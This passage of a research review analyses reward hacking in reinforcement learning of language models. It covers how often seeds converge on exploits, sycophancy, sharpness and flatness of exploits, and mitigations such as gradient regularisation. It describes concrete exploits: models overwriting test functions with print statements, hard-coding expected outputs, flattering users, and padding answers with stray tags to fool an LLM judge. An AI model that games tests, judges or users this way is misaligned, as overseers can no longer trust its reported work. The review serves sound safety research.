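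After 120 steps, seven of the ten runs were hacking. These models passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of 60 evaluation problems, but passed all the tests on only one. Two other runs had collapsed and passed nothing. Jiang and colleagues classify the last run as "alive and honest", but it passed the visible test on only five problems and never passed all the tests. So none of the ten runs had learned to do the task properly. The three that didn't hack had mostly stopped working, so they are poor evidence that training from this starting policy often leads to honest solutions.

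Training went one of two ways in these ten runs. The gap between the share of problems on which a model passes the visible test and the share on which it passes all the tests was at least 88 percentage points in the seven hacking runs and at most 8 in the other three. The mean gap of 67 points would be misleading on its own, because readers could take it to mean that each model cheats about two-thirds of the time.

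The definition of success also matters. In a related configuration, the runs collapsed to solving nothing. A rule based only on the gap would have classified them as honest, because a model that passes no tests has no gap. Jiang and colleagues adopted their three categories for this reason.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, report more complete agreement across seeds. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems and gave the models permission to overwrite the function that tests their code, without telling them to use it. Both models went through the same three stages with all five seeds. For about ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but failed, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own program couldn't pass. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly for about fifteen more steps. Finally, they returned to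 rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only print a message, and this strategy became dominant.

At the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its attempts on separate problems and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. When Wu and Tang trained the same models without permission to change the tests and allowed this only during the evaluation, the rates were 2.5% and 1.9%. All five runs of each model followed this path, which puts each model's chance of following it above 55%. The ten runs together put the average of the two chances above 74%.

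The sampling account predicts this agreement. From the first training step, many rollouts tried to rewrite the tests, so discovering the idea didn't depend on luck with any seed. The models only had to find a version that worked, and 256 rollouts per step gave them many chances.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can reach the same exploit at different times. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times under each of eight recipes, which varied the order of the problems, the number of attempts and the learning rate. They repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half and used the median time until hacking took over in one half to predict the median in the other. The predictions were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the recipe that saved the most hackable problems until last.

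One recipe, with a learning rate less than half that of the other seven, produced no error at all. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset when hacking never reaches half of the rollouts, so probably none of this recipe's ten runs reached that threshold. If so, the chance of reaching it under this recipe was below 26%. All eight recipes began from the same weights, with the same loophole. The lower learning rate may only have delayed hacking past the end of the run, but for training of a fixed length, the basin a run ends in depends on the recipe as well as the starting point.

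Separate runs can also end in the same exploit because the prompt describes it. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on problems whose tests it could read but not change. In the prompt, they told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and said that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. Averaged over the seeds, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. But under this prompt, the model already took a shortcut in about a fifth of its attempts before any reinforcement learning. With an earlier version of the prompt, which said only that the tests were read-only, it had not cheated in 160 attempts, and its rate in a larger sample was about 1%. The agreement between these seeds therefore shows how training amplifies a shortcut described in the prompt, but it is much weaker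 evidence that training would have found the shortcut without that description.

### Several base models in one environment

Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in their LeetCode environment, with final hacking rates of 79.0% and 75.2%. They don't give a seed count for these two models. All four of their base models learned to rewrite the tests, while only two of eight models in Countdown-Code learned to hack without fine-tuning on cheating examples.

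The difficulty of the honest task probably accounts for part of the difference. When trained without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini reached a success rate of only 15% on LeetCode, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 7%. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to rewriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which still solved fewer problems, did return to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could influence the weights at each step. The lower they set the limit, from 50 down to 10, the sooner both models started hacking successfully. So whether two base models end in the same exploit can depend on how much reward each can earn honestly.

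Language models of different sizes settled on the same exploit when Çağatan and Zhao had them play text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. In Boat Race, the player is supposed to complete laps of a circuit and earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. It can earn points faster than a wandering player by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow and back off.

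Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all scored close to the minimum. Training led every size to the same back-and-forth loop. The 7-billion and 14-billion models ended with a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, whereas completing laps would have given a true reward of about 50. The 7-billion model had three seeds, which supports a rate above 37% for runs ending in this loop. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion run before it had fully converged, and they don't give a seed count for it in this game.

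In Boat Race, completing laps would have earned more proxy reward than the loop, up to a maximum of about 50. The models learned the loop because they found it immediately and never sampled a full lap. Training thus reliably reached an exploit that scored far below the best available behaviour, so this result does not support the idea that training finds the most extreme exploit.

In another game, Island Navigation, agreement between runs weakened in a larger model. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because it ended the game just as reaching the goal did. Ending the game early also avoided the penalty for each further step. With 14 billion weights, one seed learned to reach the real goal and earned almost the maximum reward, but other seeds did not. The proxy and the true reward are the same in this game, so the failure isn't reward hacking as defined here. But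 the difference between seeds shows that one successful run is weak evidence of what a larger model will do reliably.

Researchers had seen exploits depend on model size before they trained language models this way. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents of different capacities trained on flawed rewards in tasks such as traffic control. In one task, the proxy reward was the average speed of the cars. Larger networks, but not smaller ones, learned to stop cars from joining the motorway, which kept the cars already on it moving fast while those on the slip road waited. Because this behaviour appeared abruptly as the networks grew, repeated runs at a single small size would have given a false sense of safety.

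All of the Qwen2.5 models come from one developer and share much of their training data, so the four sizes are not independent starting points. Models fine-tuned from the same base are even more alike, but they are useful for this question because they share a parameter space. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) starts from the open model gpt-oss-20b and two variants with extra training meant to give them a principled character. It trains all three with reinforcement learning in coding environments that contain loopholes, and repeats the training runs. It then measures hacking on separate tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating or special-casing. The character training did not prevent hacking. This is close to a direct test of one basin at several points, and the points that the character training reached were still inside it. However, fine-tuning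 usually moves the weights only a short way, so the test covers a small neighbourhood.

### Finished models from different developers

Models from different companies overlap much less in the specific exploits they use than the training experiments might suggest. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested twelve models on 21 text games with four kinds of planted loophole. Averaged over the four kinds, hacking rates ranged from 8.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

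The models differed more in their use of individual exploits than in their average rates. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of its attempts, while five other models never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro altered its opponent's instructions in 31% of its attempts, and no other model exceeded 6%. A bug in the game's code was the only loophole that all twelve models used. Gemini exploited it least often, at 8%, and the highest rate was 50%. Kimi K2.5, which had ignored the answer file in the ten-game Wordle test, read its opponent's instructions in 31% of its attempts elsewhere.

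Çağatan and Zhao found a similar contrast in Boat Race without training any models themselves. GPT-5-mini fell into the two-tile loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and came close to the maximum true reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which has the same developer and size as the Thinking model, did badly and still trailed far behind it after the researchers told it to complete laps.

These comparisons measure what models do when they encounter a loophole, usually one that was not in their training. A low rate doesn't show that reinforcement learning on the loophole would fail to produce the exploit. The Qwen2.5 models had no loop habit in Boat Race before training either. But the variety counts against the claim that modern training pushes all models into one general pattern of cheating. It fits better with many separate exploits, each likely after some training histories.

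### Reward models trained from different seeds

When the proxy reward comes from a reward model, another question is whether retraining that model with a different seed would produce the same errors for a policy to exploit.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same human preferences. In some groups, all five started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In others, each model also had a different pretraining seed. All the models were about equally accurate on responses like those in their training data, but their scores differed much more on the unusual responses that a policy produces when it optimises against them.

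Such disagreements are useful because an exploit that scores highly on one reward model may score poorly on others. Policies trained on the combined score of several reward models exploited reward errors less than those trained on a single model's score. Combining models with different pretraining seeds helped more than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, so changing the fine-tuning seed alone evidently leaves much of a reward model's behaviour unchanged.

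Even the most varied groups of reward models left some exploits in place, because all the members made the same mistake. One policy wrote more and more of its answers as lists because every reward model scored lists too highly. In summarization, policies learned to leave out specific details such as numbers, which are easy to get wrong. The reward models had learned these biases from the same data, and no choice of seed could remove them.

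Later work helps explain why fine-tuning seeds produce so little variety. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaged their weights into a single model. This model performed well and was more robust than the individual ones. Averaging usually ruins networks that started from different random weights, so its success here suggests that the fine-tuned models lie in one connected region where the networks all perform well.

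If the developers retrained the reward model with a new seed, exploits of errors that depend on the seed would disappear, but exploits of errors that come from the data would remain.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the strongest candidate for an exploit with a broad basin. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) measured it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and they shifted their answers towards a user's mistaken guess. They also repeated users' errors, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

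Sharma and colleagues then looked for the source in about 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response a person would prefer. A reward model trained on such comparisons scored a well-written sycophantic answer higher than a plain truthful one 95% of the time. The proxy reward therefore encouraged flattery, for reasons that would also apply to other developers who collect human ratings.

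The softmax rule shows why training should find flattery so easily. Suppose a model gives only flattering or plain answers, and flattering answers make up a share p and earn d more reward. The logit for flattery then rises at a rate of p(1 − p)d, which is 0.21d when p = 0.3. An exploit such as rewriting a test might start at p = 0.0001. Even if its reward advantage were 100d, its logit would rise at a rate of only about 0.01d, roughly 21 times more slowly.

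Flattery also comes in degrees. An answer can open with a compliment, soften a criticism, or leave one out, and raters may like each version slightly more than the one before. Training can therefore reach sycophancy in small steps, each raising the reward, from almost any point where an ordinary assistant might start.

There is evidence that the starting policies already tend toward sycophancy before they are rewarded for human approval. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions more as they grew larger, and more still after training to follow instructions, which used worked examples rather than human approval as a reward. People on the internet often agree with whoever they are talking to, so a model that imitates them will too.

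*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update, released on 25 April that year, that made GPT-4o praise users excessively and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new model.

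The episode involved a single training run, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an update would go wrong. But it illustrates how small a change can cause the problem. OpenAI had adjusted a mixture of rewards for a model that millions of people already used, and the usual tests didn't detect the result.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found sycophancy in the models of every developer they tested. They gave eleven models accounts of users' personal conduct, and the models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when an account mentioned deception or manipulation. In the accompanying experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and said they would be more likely to use such a model again. A reward based on approval would pass these preferences on to the next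 model.

In *SycEval* (2025), by Fanous and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each changed their answers in 57% to 62% of cases after a user objected, a much narrower range than the 0% to 60% among the planted loopholes. About three-quarters of the changed answers went from wrong to right, which the models' designers would usually welcome. About 15% of all cases went from right to wrong. The narrow range therefore reflects a general willingness to yield to objections more than an exploit.

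Optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against a reward model, through selection or training, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by briefly fine-tuning on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth. The basin is broad under objectives that reward approval, but the same networks moved out of it without much difficulty when the objective changed.

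### Common causes and missing runs

Sycophancy in different developers' assistants is not strong evidence of a broad basin, because the developers did not work independently. They train on overlapping text from the internet, hire raters with similar tastes and give them similar instructions, copy one another's methods, and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models. A shared preference for flattery among raters would be enough to make every assistant sycophantic.

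When separate training runs end in the same exploit, that agreement doesn't show how much of the nearby parameter space the exploit occupies. If a hundred companies all rewarded flattery and started from models that already flatter a little, all hundred would probably produce sycophantic assistants, even if sycophantic networks filled only a billionth of parameter space.

The coding experiments have their own common causes. Their base models have all read large amounts of code, including tests that programmers have disabled or weakened. Many of the experiments also use the same training algorithm and take their coding problems from the same sources. Wu and Tang use the same function name as Deng and colleagues for the test that the model may replace, and nearly the same reward, so the two groups' results are closer to two samples of one experiment than to independent confirmation.

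Published examples are also a selected sample. *Specification Gaming* (2020), by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a catalogue of around 60 cases in which a system satisfied its objective in an unintended way. The catalogue shows what can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody submits the runs in which the system behaved as intended. Sixty cases could come from 100 runs, a rate of 60%, or from 100,000 runs, a rate of 0.06%.

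Experiments with a known number of seeds avoid part of this problem, but researchers choose settings that are likely to produce exploits. Jiang and colleagues rewrote their prompt after the first version produced no cheating. Çağatan and Zhao picked four of their nine games for reinforcement learning because these showed distinct and well-understood failures. Wu and Tang deliberately gave their models write access to the tests and note that a real coding system would not normally allow this. These choices are legitimate and all three papers disclose them, but a rate of 70% or 100% from such an experiment was measured in environments selected for their exploits. Catalogues of exploits seldom include results like the six models in Countdown-Code that got better at the puzzle instead of learning to cheat.

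The filter can also work in the other direction. Developers who notice an exploit during training usually repair the environment, change the reward or abandon the run, so the exploits they can detect are underrepresented in the models they release. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 warning from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could remove them. Outsiders don't know how many runs developers have stopped, or how often those runs had ended in the same exploit.

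## Whether exploits disappear when the weights are slightly changed

If training runs with different seeds all find the same exploit, training reaches it reliably, but the exploit may still need precise weights to work. To test this, researchers change a trained model's weights slightly and record how much reward it loses, which is a measure of sharpness.

Nobody can try every change to billions of weights, so researchers either use the gradient to guess which change would be worst or sample changes at random. Random sampling would make an exploit that is fragile in a single direction look robust, because in a space of a billion dimensions, a random change of length r moves the weights by only about r/32,000 along any one direction.

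### Why averaging hides narrow peaks

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and average the reward over the noise. If J(w) is the reward at weights w, and ε is a vector of standard normal numbers, the smoothed reward is

J_σ(w) = E[J(w + σε)].

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives this average as the objective of evolution strategies, a family of training methods that try random changes to the weights.

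Now suppose an exploit is a Gaussian-shaped peak of height h. It has width s in each of d directions, and movement in any other direction makes no difference. Averaging over the noise in one direction multiplies the height by s/√(s² + σ²). The noise is independent across directions, so the factors multiply, and at the top of the peak the smoothed reward is

h · (s² / (s² + σ²))^(d/2).

With h = 10 and s = σ, this is 5 for d = 2 and about 0.01 for d = 20. In 20 directions, the noise typically moves the weights about 4.5 widths from the top, where the peak's reward is almost zero. A wide plateau with a reward of 1 would keep its full value. A method that climbs the smoothed reward would therefore favor the peak when d is 6 or less and the plateau when d is 7 or more, although the peak is ten times as high. The result depends on the number of directions in which the exploit is fragile. With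 only one, the peak keeps 7.1 of its 10 points.

Ordinary policy-gradient training follows the slope of J at the current weights and doesn't average over weight changes, so a narrow peak causes trouble only if the steps overshoot it. For plain gradient ascent with learning rate α, the weights can settle on the peak if αh/s² is less than 2. (The exact limit differs for the Adam optimiser, which most real runs use, because it scales the step for each weight separately.) With α = 10⁻⁵ and h = 1, the peak must be wider than about 0.0022. But noise of 0.001 per weight would leave a peak of that width with 16% of its height if d = 20, and 0.01% if d = 100. Gradient ascent can therefore settle on some peaks that averaging would almost erase.

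### From flatness to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues give the most detailed argument that exploits tend to be sharp. They start from the known result that penalising large gradients steers training towards flat regions. In a flat region, small changes to the weights shift the model's responses slightly without lowering the reward much, so the proxy reward can't vary steeply between similar responses. If the true reward varies only gradually between similar responses, a proxy that varies steeply must be wrong about some of them.

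The last step has an explicit formula. In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference between their true rewards. Let m be the largest possible difference in true reward between two similar responses. Suppose that a share P of the pairs of responses the model samples are similar and yet differ by more than K in proxy reward, where K is greater than m. Then the proxy's error in predicting preferences exceeds that of the true reward by at least

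2 (g(K) − g(m))² P.

With K = 3, m = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.022, on a scale where random guessing gives an error of 0.69.

The formula shows that a steep proxy is inaccurate, but not the converse, so it can't establish that exploits in general are sharp. The proof also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, so applying it to text would require a measure of distance between responses under which the true reward changes gradually. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 13" are almost the same text, but only one can be correct. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but accept that the true reward in reasoning tasks may still change abruptly.

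### Reference resets

Their first experiments concern the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A reference reset makes the current model the new reference point for this penalty, and they usually did this every 200 steps. Huang and colleagues' theorem on coverage suggested that resets would keep high-scoring responses, including exploits, within reach. In these experiments, resets usually raised the true reward.

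The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward. Pythia 1B's summaries beat the human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% of the time with resets. Two of the other three models also improved by several points or more with resets, while Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at about 82%.

In theory, k rounds of training with resets between them and a penalty of strength β have the same optimal policy as one round with strength β/k. When Ackermann and colleagues compared the two after 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Two policies can therefore earn about the same proxy reward but differ greatly in true reward, and which one a run reaches depends on the path it takes.

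The researchers measured sharpness as the largest fall in reward caused by any of 32 random changes to the weights of Pythia 1B at each checkpoint. After each reset, the gradient grew rapidly while the reward rose. Once the reward levelled off, the size of the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's prediction error all fell together. This fits the theory that flatness makes the reward model more accurate, but all three could instead depend on the time since the last reset.

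### Fooling a judge on school mathematics

Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients directly. Training maximises J − γ‖∇J‖² instead of J, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. Both calculations use the same rollouts, so this adds little time. On one set of mathematics problems, it added about 0.09 seconds to a step in which generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

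Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes and used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the correct answer and the model's response, then scored the response from 1 to 5. This score was the main part of the proxy reward. For comparison, they trained other models with a simple rule that checked the final answer. The table shows the share of test problems that each model actually solved.

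| Training method | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% |
| Penalty for drift | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the judge's scores for the 0.5B model rose steeply while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to fill its answers with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, which disrupted the judge's scoring. The 1.5B model ended up solving almost nothing. The 0.5B figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds, but the 1.5B figures have no reported spread.

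Gradient regularisation also helped when the rule replaced the judge, so part of its benefit doesn't come from avoiding exploits. But it added only about 3 to 4 percentage points with the rule, compared with 20 and 66 points with the judge. It didn't fully remove the effect of a weak judge, since the smaller model's solve rate was still 15 points lower than that of its counterpart trained with the rule.

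Ordinary training found the exploits in these runs even though they appeared to be sharp. The evidence for sharpness is indirect, because it comes from the size of the gradient rather than from the test with 32 random changes. If the exploits were sharp, this result counts against the version of the narrow view in which sharpness alone keeps training from finding them. Sharpness kept training away from the exploit only when the method penalised large gradients.

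Gradient regularisation places no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, so it does not work simply by keeping the model close. In a separate instruction-following experiment, the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times for a 1.5B model, including reward model training. Gradient regularisation beat the drift penalty every time, by about 2 to 3 points. Reference resets did best in the repeat with the most accurate reward model, where there was less to exploit.

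### Training on the averaged reward

If exploits are narrow in many directions, a method that climbs the smoothed reward should tend to miss them. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used such a method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to train language models with billions of weights. At each step, they made 30 copies of the model, added different Gaussian noise to each copy's weights and scored each one. They then moved the original weights in the direction of the noise added to copies that scored above average, and away from the noise added to the others.

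One experiment compared evolution strategies with GRPO, the policy-gradient method used in many of the coding experiments, for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, with four seeds per setting. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one, so a meaningless string of the right length would score perfectly. With little or no penalty for drift, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies never did, even without such a penalty, and they earned as much reward or more.

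The published results are a very small test of the idea that averaging protects against exploits. They cover eight runs of evolution strategies, at two noise levels, and none ended in the exploit. If each run had the same chance of ending there, that chance could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. The training set had only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can.

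The exploit may also have been absent from the evolution strategies runs because its sampling probability was low, whether or not it was sharp. GRPO samples each token at random, so it will occasionally produce a nonsense symbol that the model considers unlikely, and training can then reinforce it. In the evolution strategies runs, each copy always chose its most probable token, so a nonsense answer could earn reward only if the noise made it the most probable answer. Qiu and colleagues point out that sampling at every token makes it easier to come across a hack. They also propose that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward landscape, but say that they have no direct evidence for this yet.

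Weight noise can also uncover behaviour that sampling misses. GRPO brought Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to at most 0.5% accuracy on number puzzles like those in Countdown-Code but without the editable test, while evolution strategies brought it to 14.4%. The extra successes were correct solutions, but the same mechanism could find a broad exploit that the starting policy almost never samples. So evolution strategies should be safer against exploits that small weight changes in many directions would break, but possibly more dangerous for exploits that survive such changes and are rare at first.

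An older experiment supports the more basic claim that evolution strategies favour robust weights, though it concerns robustness in general rather than exploits. Qiu and colleagues recount that in 2018 Lehman and colleagues trained a network of about 167,000 weights with evolution strategies and, separately, with a conventional finite-difference estimate of the gradient. The networks trained with evolution strategies withstood changes to their weights better, because the method had optimised the average reward of a population of altered networks.

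*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) examines language models during training on Sudoku and Countdown puzzles, using 300 copies with altered weights made from checkpoints taken every 100 steps. Larger changes to the starting model made the rewards more variable but hardly affected their average. By step 100, larger changes consistently lowered the reward. In this sense, training with evolution strategies had moved the model to a more fragile region of parameter space.

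If a model can't solve a puzzle, changing its weights can't make its performance much worse. The starting model's flatness may therefore reflect its lack of skill. Honest skills can be fragile too, so to show that exploits are unusually sharp, researchers would need to compare exploiting models with honest ones that earn a similar proxy reward.

### Flattening the reward in image generation

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) studies image generators trained to score highly on a network that predicts human preferences. These generators can find exploits more directly than the language models above because the reward network is differentiable. Training can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, without first sampling a successful exploit. Kim and Sim compare the result to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes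 that make a classifier badly wrong.

One study tracked sharpness while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preference model HPSv2. It defined sharpness as the drop in score when an image was altered slightly in the direction that lowered the score most. Sharpness correlated negatively with image quality as measured by two other preference models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67).

This is sharpness in image space, however, not parameter space. It shows that the score depends on fine details of the pixels, but a generator might still produce those details reliably after its weights had changed. The exploit would then be sharp in image space and flat in parameter space. The two judges of quality were also proxies, and they may share some of HPSv2's errors.

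At each step, the training method that Kim and Sim propose slightly changes both the weights and the generated image in the direction that lowers the score most, then improves the score at that point. They report that each kind of change helps by itself and that the combination works best.

On one set of prompts, the existing method AlignProp alone raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, which looks like mild reward hacking. Adding flattening raised the HPSv2 score to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. The exploiting model was therefore far from the highest available proxy reward. Its exploit scored lower than better images would have, much like the language models' exploits in Boat Race. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they describe this study as too small to be conclusive.

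### An exploit that flattening only delayed

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026; a different group from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva) report a less favourable result in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two.

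They then tried gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each update at nearby weights where the objective is worse. After one pass, the true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularisation and 0.44 with sharpness-aware minimisation. After two passes, it was zero with both.

Either this exploit was flat enough for both methods to settle on it, or the methods were too weak as used here and stronger settings might have worked. Ackermann and colleagues had to tune the strength of their penalty for some tasks, though not for mathematics. The paper is a preliminary study and doesn't report the number of seeds, but its result is a reason not to treat the judge experiments as typical of all exploits.

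Deng, Huang and colleagues mainly studied the direction of training. For each weight matrix, they found the direction in the layer's output that the total weight change since the start of training affected most strongly. They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80. In a run without hacking, the average similarity was around 0.8, where 1 means the direction did not change. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

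A network's weights can change direction during training even in a flat region of parameter space, so a change of direction doesn't show that the region is sharp. The hacking model first improved at mathematics and then began exploiting the loophole, so it would be surprising if its weights had kept moving in the same direction. A run that exploited the loophole from the first step might follow a straight path. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the model switched strategies than that the exploit is narrow.

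The researchers also used these directions to prevent hacking. They trained the model briefly on clean worked examples, found the one, five or ten strongest directions of change, and let reinforcement learning change the weights only along those. After two passes, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53. Its peak was at least as high as the 0.505 of ordinary training, so the restriction did not just slow all learning down. This suggests that the model would have reached the exploit fastest by moving in directions that the clean examples had not used. The exploit could lie in those directions and still occupy a very broad region of parameter space.

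### A steep slope and a sharp peak

The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, however sharp the peak is. Near the top, the gradient has size kx, where k is the peak's curvature and x is the distance from the top. A large gradient can therefore mean that the peak is sharp or that the weights are far from the top.

In the judge runs, the gradient grew as hacking began. The softmax rule predicts such a rise for any exploit, because the gradient for the exploit's logit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's probability. This factor rises from about 0.01 when p is 1% to 0.25 when p is 50%, then falls back to about 0.01 when p is 99%. The gradient would therefore rise and then fall as the exploit took over, even if training ended in a flat region.

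Using random changes to the weights doesn't completely avoid the problem. On a constant slope, adding Gaussian noise of size σ to every weight changes the reward by σ‖∇J‖ times a standard normal random variable. The worst of 32 such changes lowers the reward by about 2σ‖∇J‖. Sharpness measured by this worst drop would therefore rise and fall with the size of the gradient, even though the slope has no peak.

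The measurements are more informative once the reward has levelled off, because training noise then keeps the weights jittering around the peak, and the same jitter produces larger gradients on a sharper peak. In the summarisation runs of Ackermann and colleagues, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's error decreased mostly in this later phase. This supports their theory better than the burst of large gradients at the start of hacking does.

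Gradient regularisation may work partly by making the transition to an exploit harder. As an exploit takes over, p has to pass through its middle range, where the gradient is large and the penalty is greatest. If this is how the method works, it would slow the takeover of flat exploits as well as sharp ones, and some would still take over eventually. The loophole experiment seems to fit this pattern. Longer training against the judge would show whether regularisation prevented that exploit or only postponed it.

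### Rescaled weights

Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to sharpness in 2017. In many networks, rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing behaviour at all.

Two networks can behave identically but lose different amounts of reward when their weights change slightly. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its behaviour depends only on the product ab. Let the reward be −(ab − 1)², which is highest when ab = 1. The network behaves identically with a = 1, b = 1 and with a = 100, b = 0.01. Adding 0.01 to b raises the product to 1.01 in the first case, and the reward falls by 0.0001. In the second case, the product rises to 2 and the reward falls by 1. By this test, the second network is 10,000 times as sharp as the first.

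Large networks contain many pairs of layers that can be adjusted in the same way, so a developer could make an exploiting model look sharper or flatter than an honest one without changing either model's answers. The size of the gradient can also be changed this way.

The objection is much more serious when comparing models with different training histories than when comparing checkpoints from one training run. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so such checkpoints are unlikely to differ by a large rescaling. One remedy is to change each weight in proportion to its size. Increasing b by 1% changes the product by 1% in both small networks, so they look equally sharp.

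### Exploits that are flat and wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy reward has flat but wrong maxima, gradient regularisation could itself cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They had not seen this in their experiments and knew of no proxy reward with such maxima.

Test-rewriting could plausibly survive small changes to the weights. A model that replaces a test with a command to print a message gets full reward for almost any message, and the same trick works on every problem. A small change to the weights might therefore alter the message without affecting the reward. The brackets and tags that fooled the judge probably had to be more exact.

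Honest solutions may be more fragile than exploits. Suppose that solving a problem takes 20 correct steps and rewriting the test takes two, and that the model gets each step right 99% of the time. It then succeeds in 82% of its attempts to solve the problem and 98% of its attempts to rewrite the test. If a change to the weights lowers the success rate per step to 97%, these figures fall to 54% and 94%. Because the exploit's success rate falls much less, a method that favours flat regions would favour the exploit.

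On this reasoning, exploits that rely on a precise error in a reward model should tend to be sharp, while short tricks that work everywhere should tend to be flat. The judge and loophole experiments are consistent with this, but they also differ in their models, data and settings, so the kind of exploit may not explain the difference in sharpness.

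## How much of the space around a trained model a behaviour fills

A network can be sensitive to parameter changes in a few directions and still belong to a large region of similar networks, so sharpness does not measure how much of parameter space an exploit fills. This volume would matter for reward hacking if training tended to end in the larger of two regions with the same reward. Researchers have debated an idea of this kind, the volume hypothesis, mainly as an explanation for why neural networks work on new data.

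### The volume hypothesis

A large image classifier has far more weights than it needs to fit its training images. Many settings of the weights label every training image correctly, but only some of them also do well on new images. Gradient descent usually finds one of these. One explanation is that gradient descent is biased towards such settings. According to the volume hypothesis, they fill most of the space of settings with equally low training loss (the error that training minimises), so a setting picked at random from that space would probably also do well on new images.

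In an early study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues examined stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. For each function a network might compute, they estimated the probability that SGD would arrive at that function after reaching zero training error. They compared this with the function's share of all randomly drawn networks with zero training error. The two probabilities correlated well, and the same tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. They concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", although smaller differences remained.

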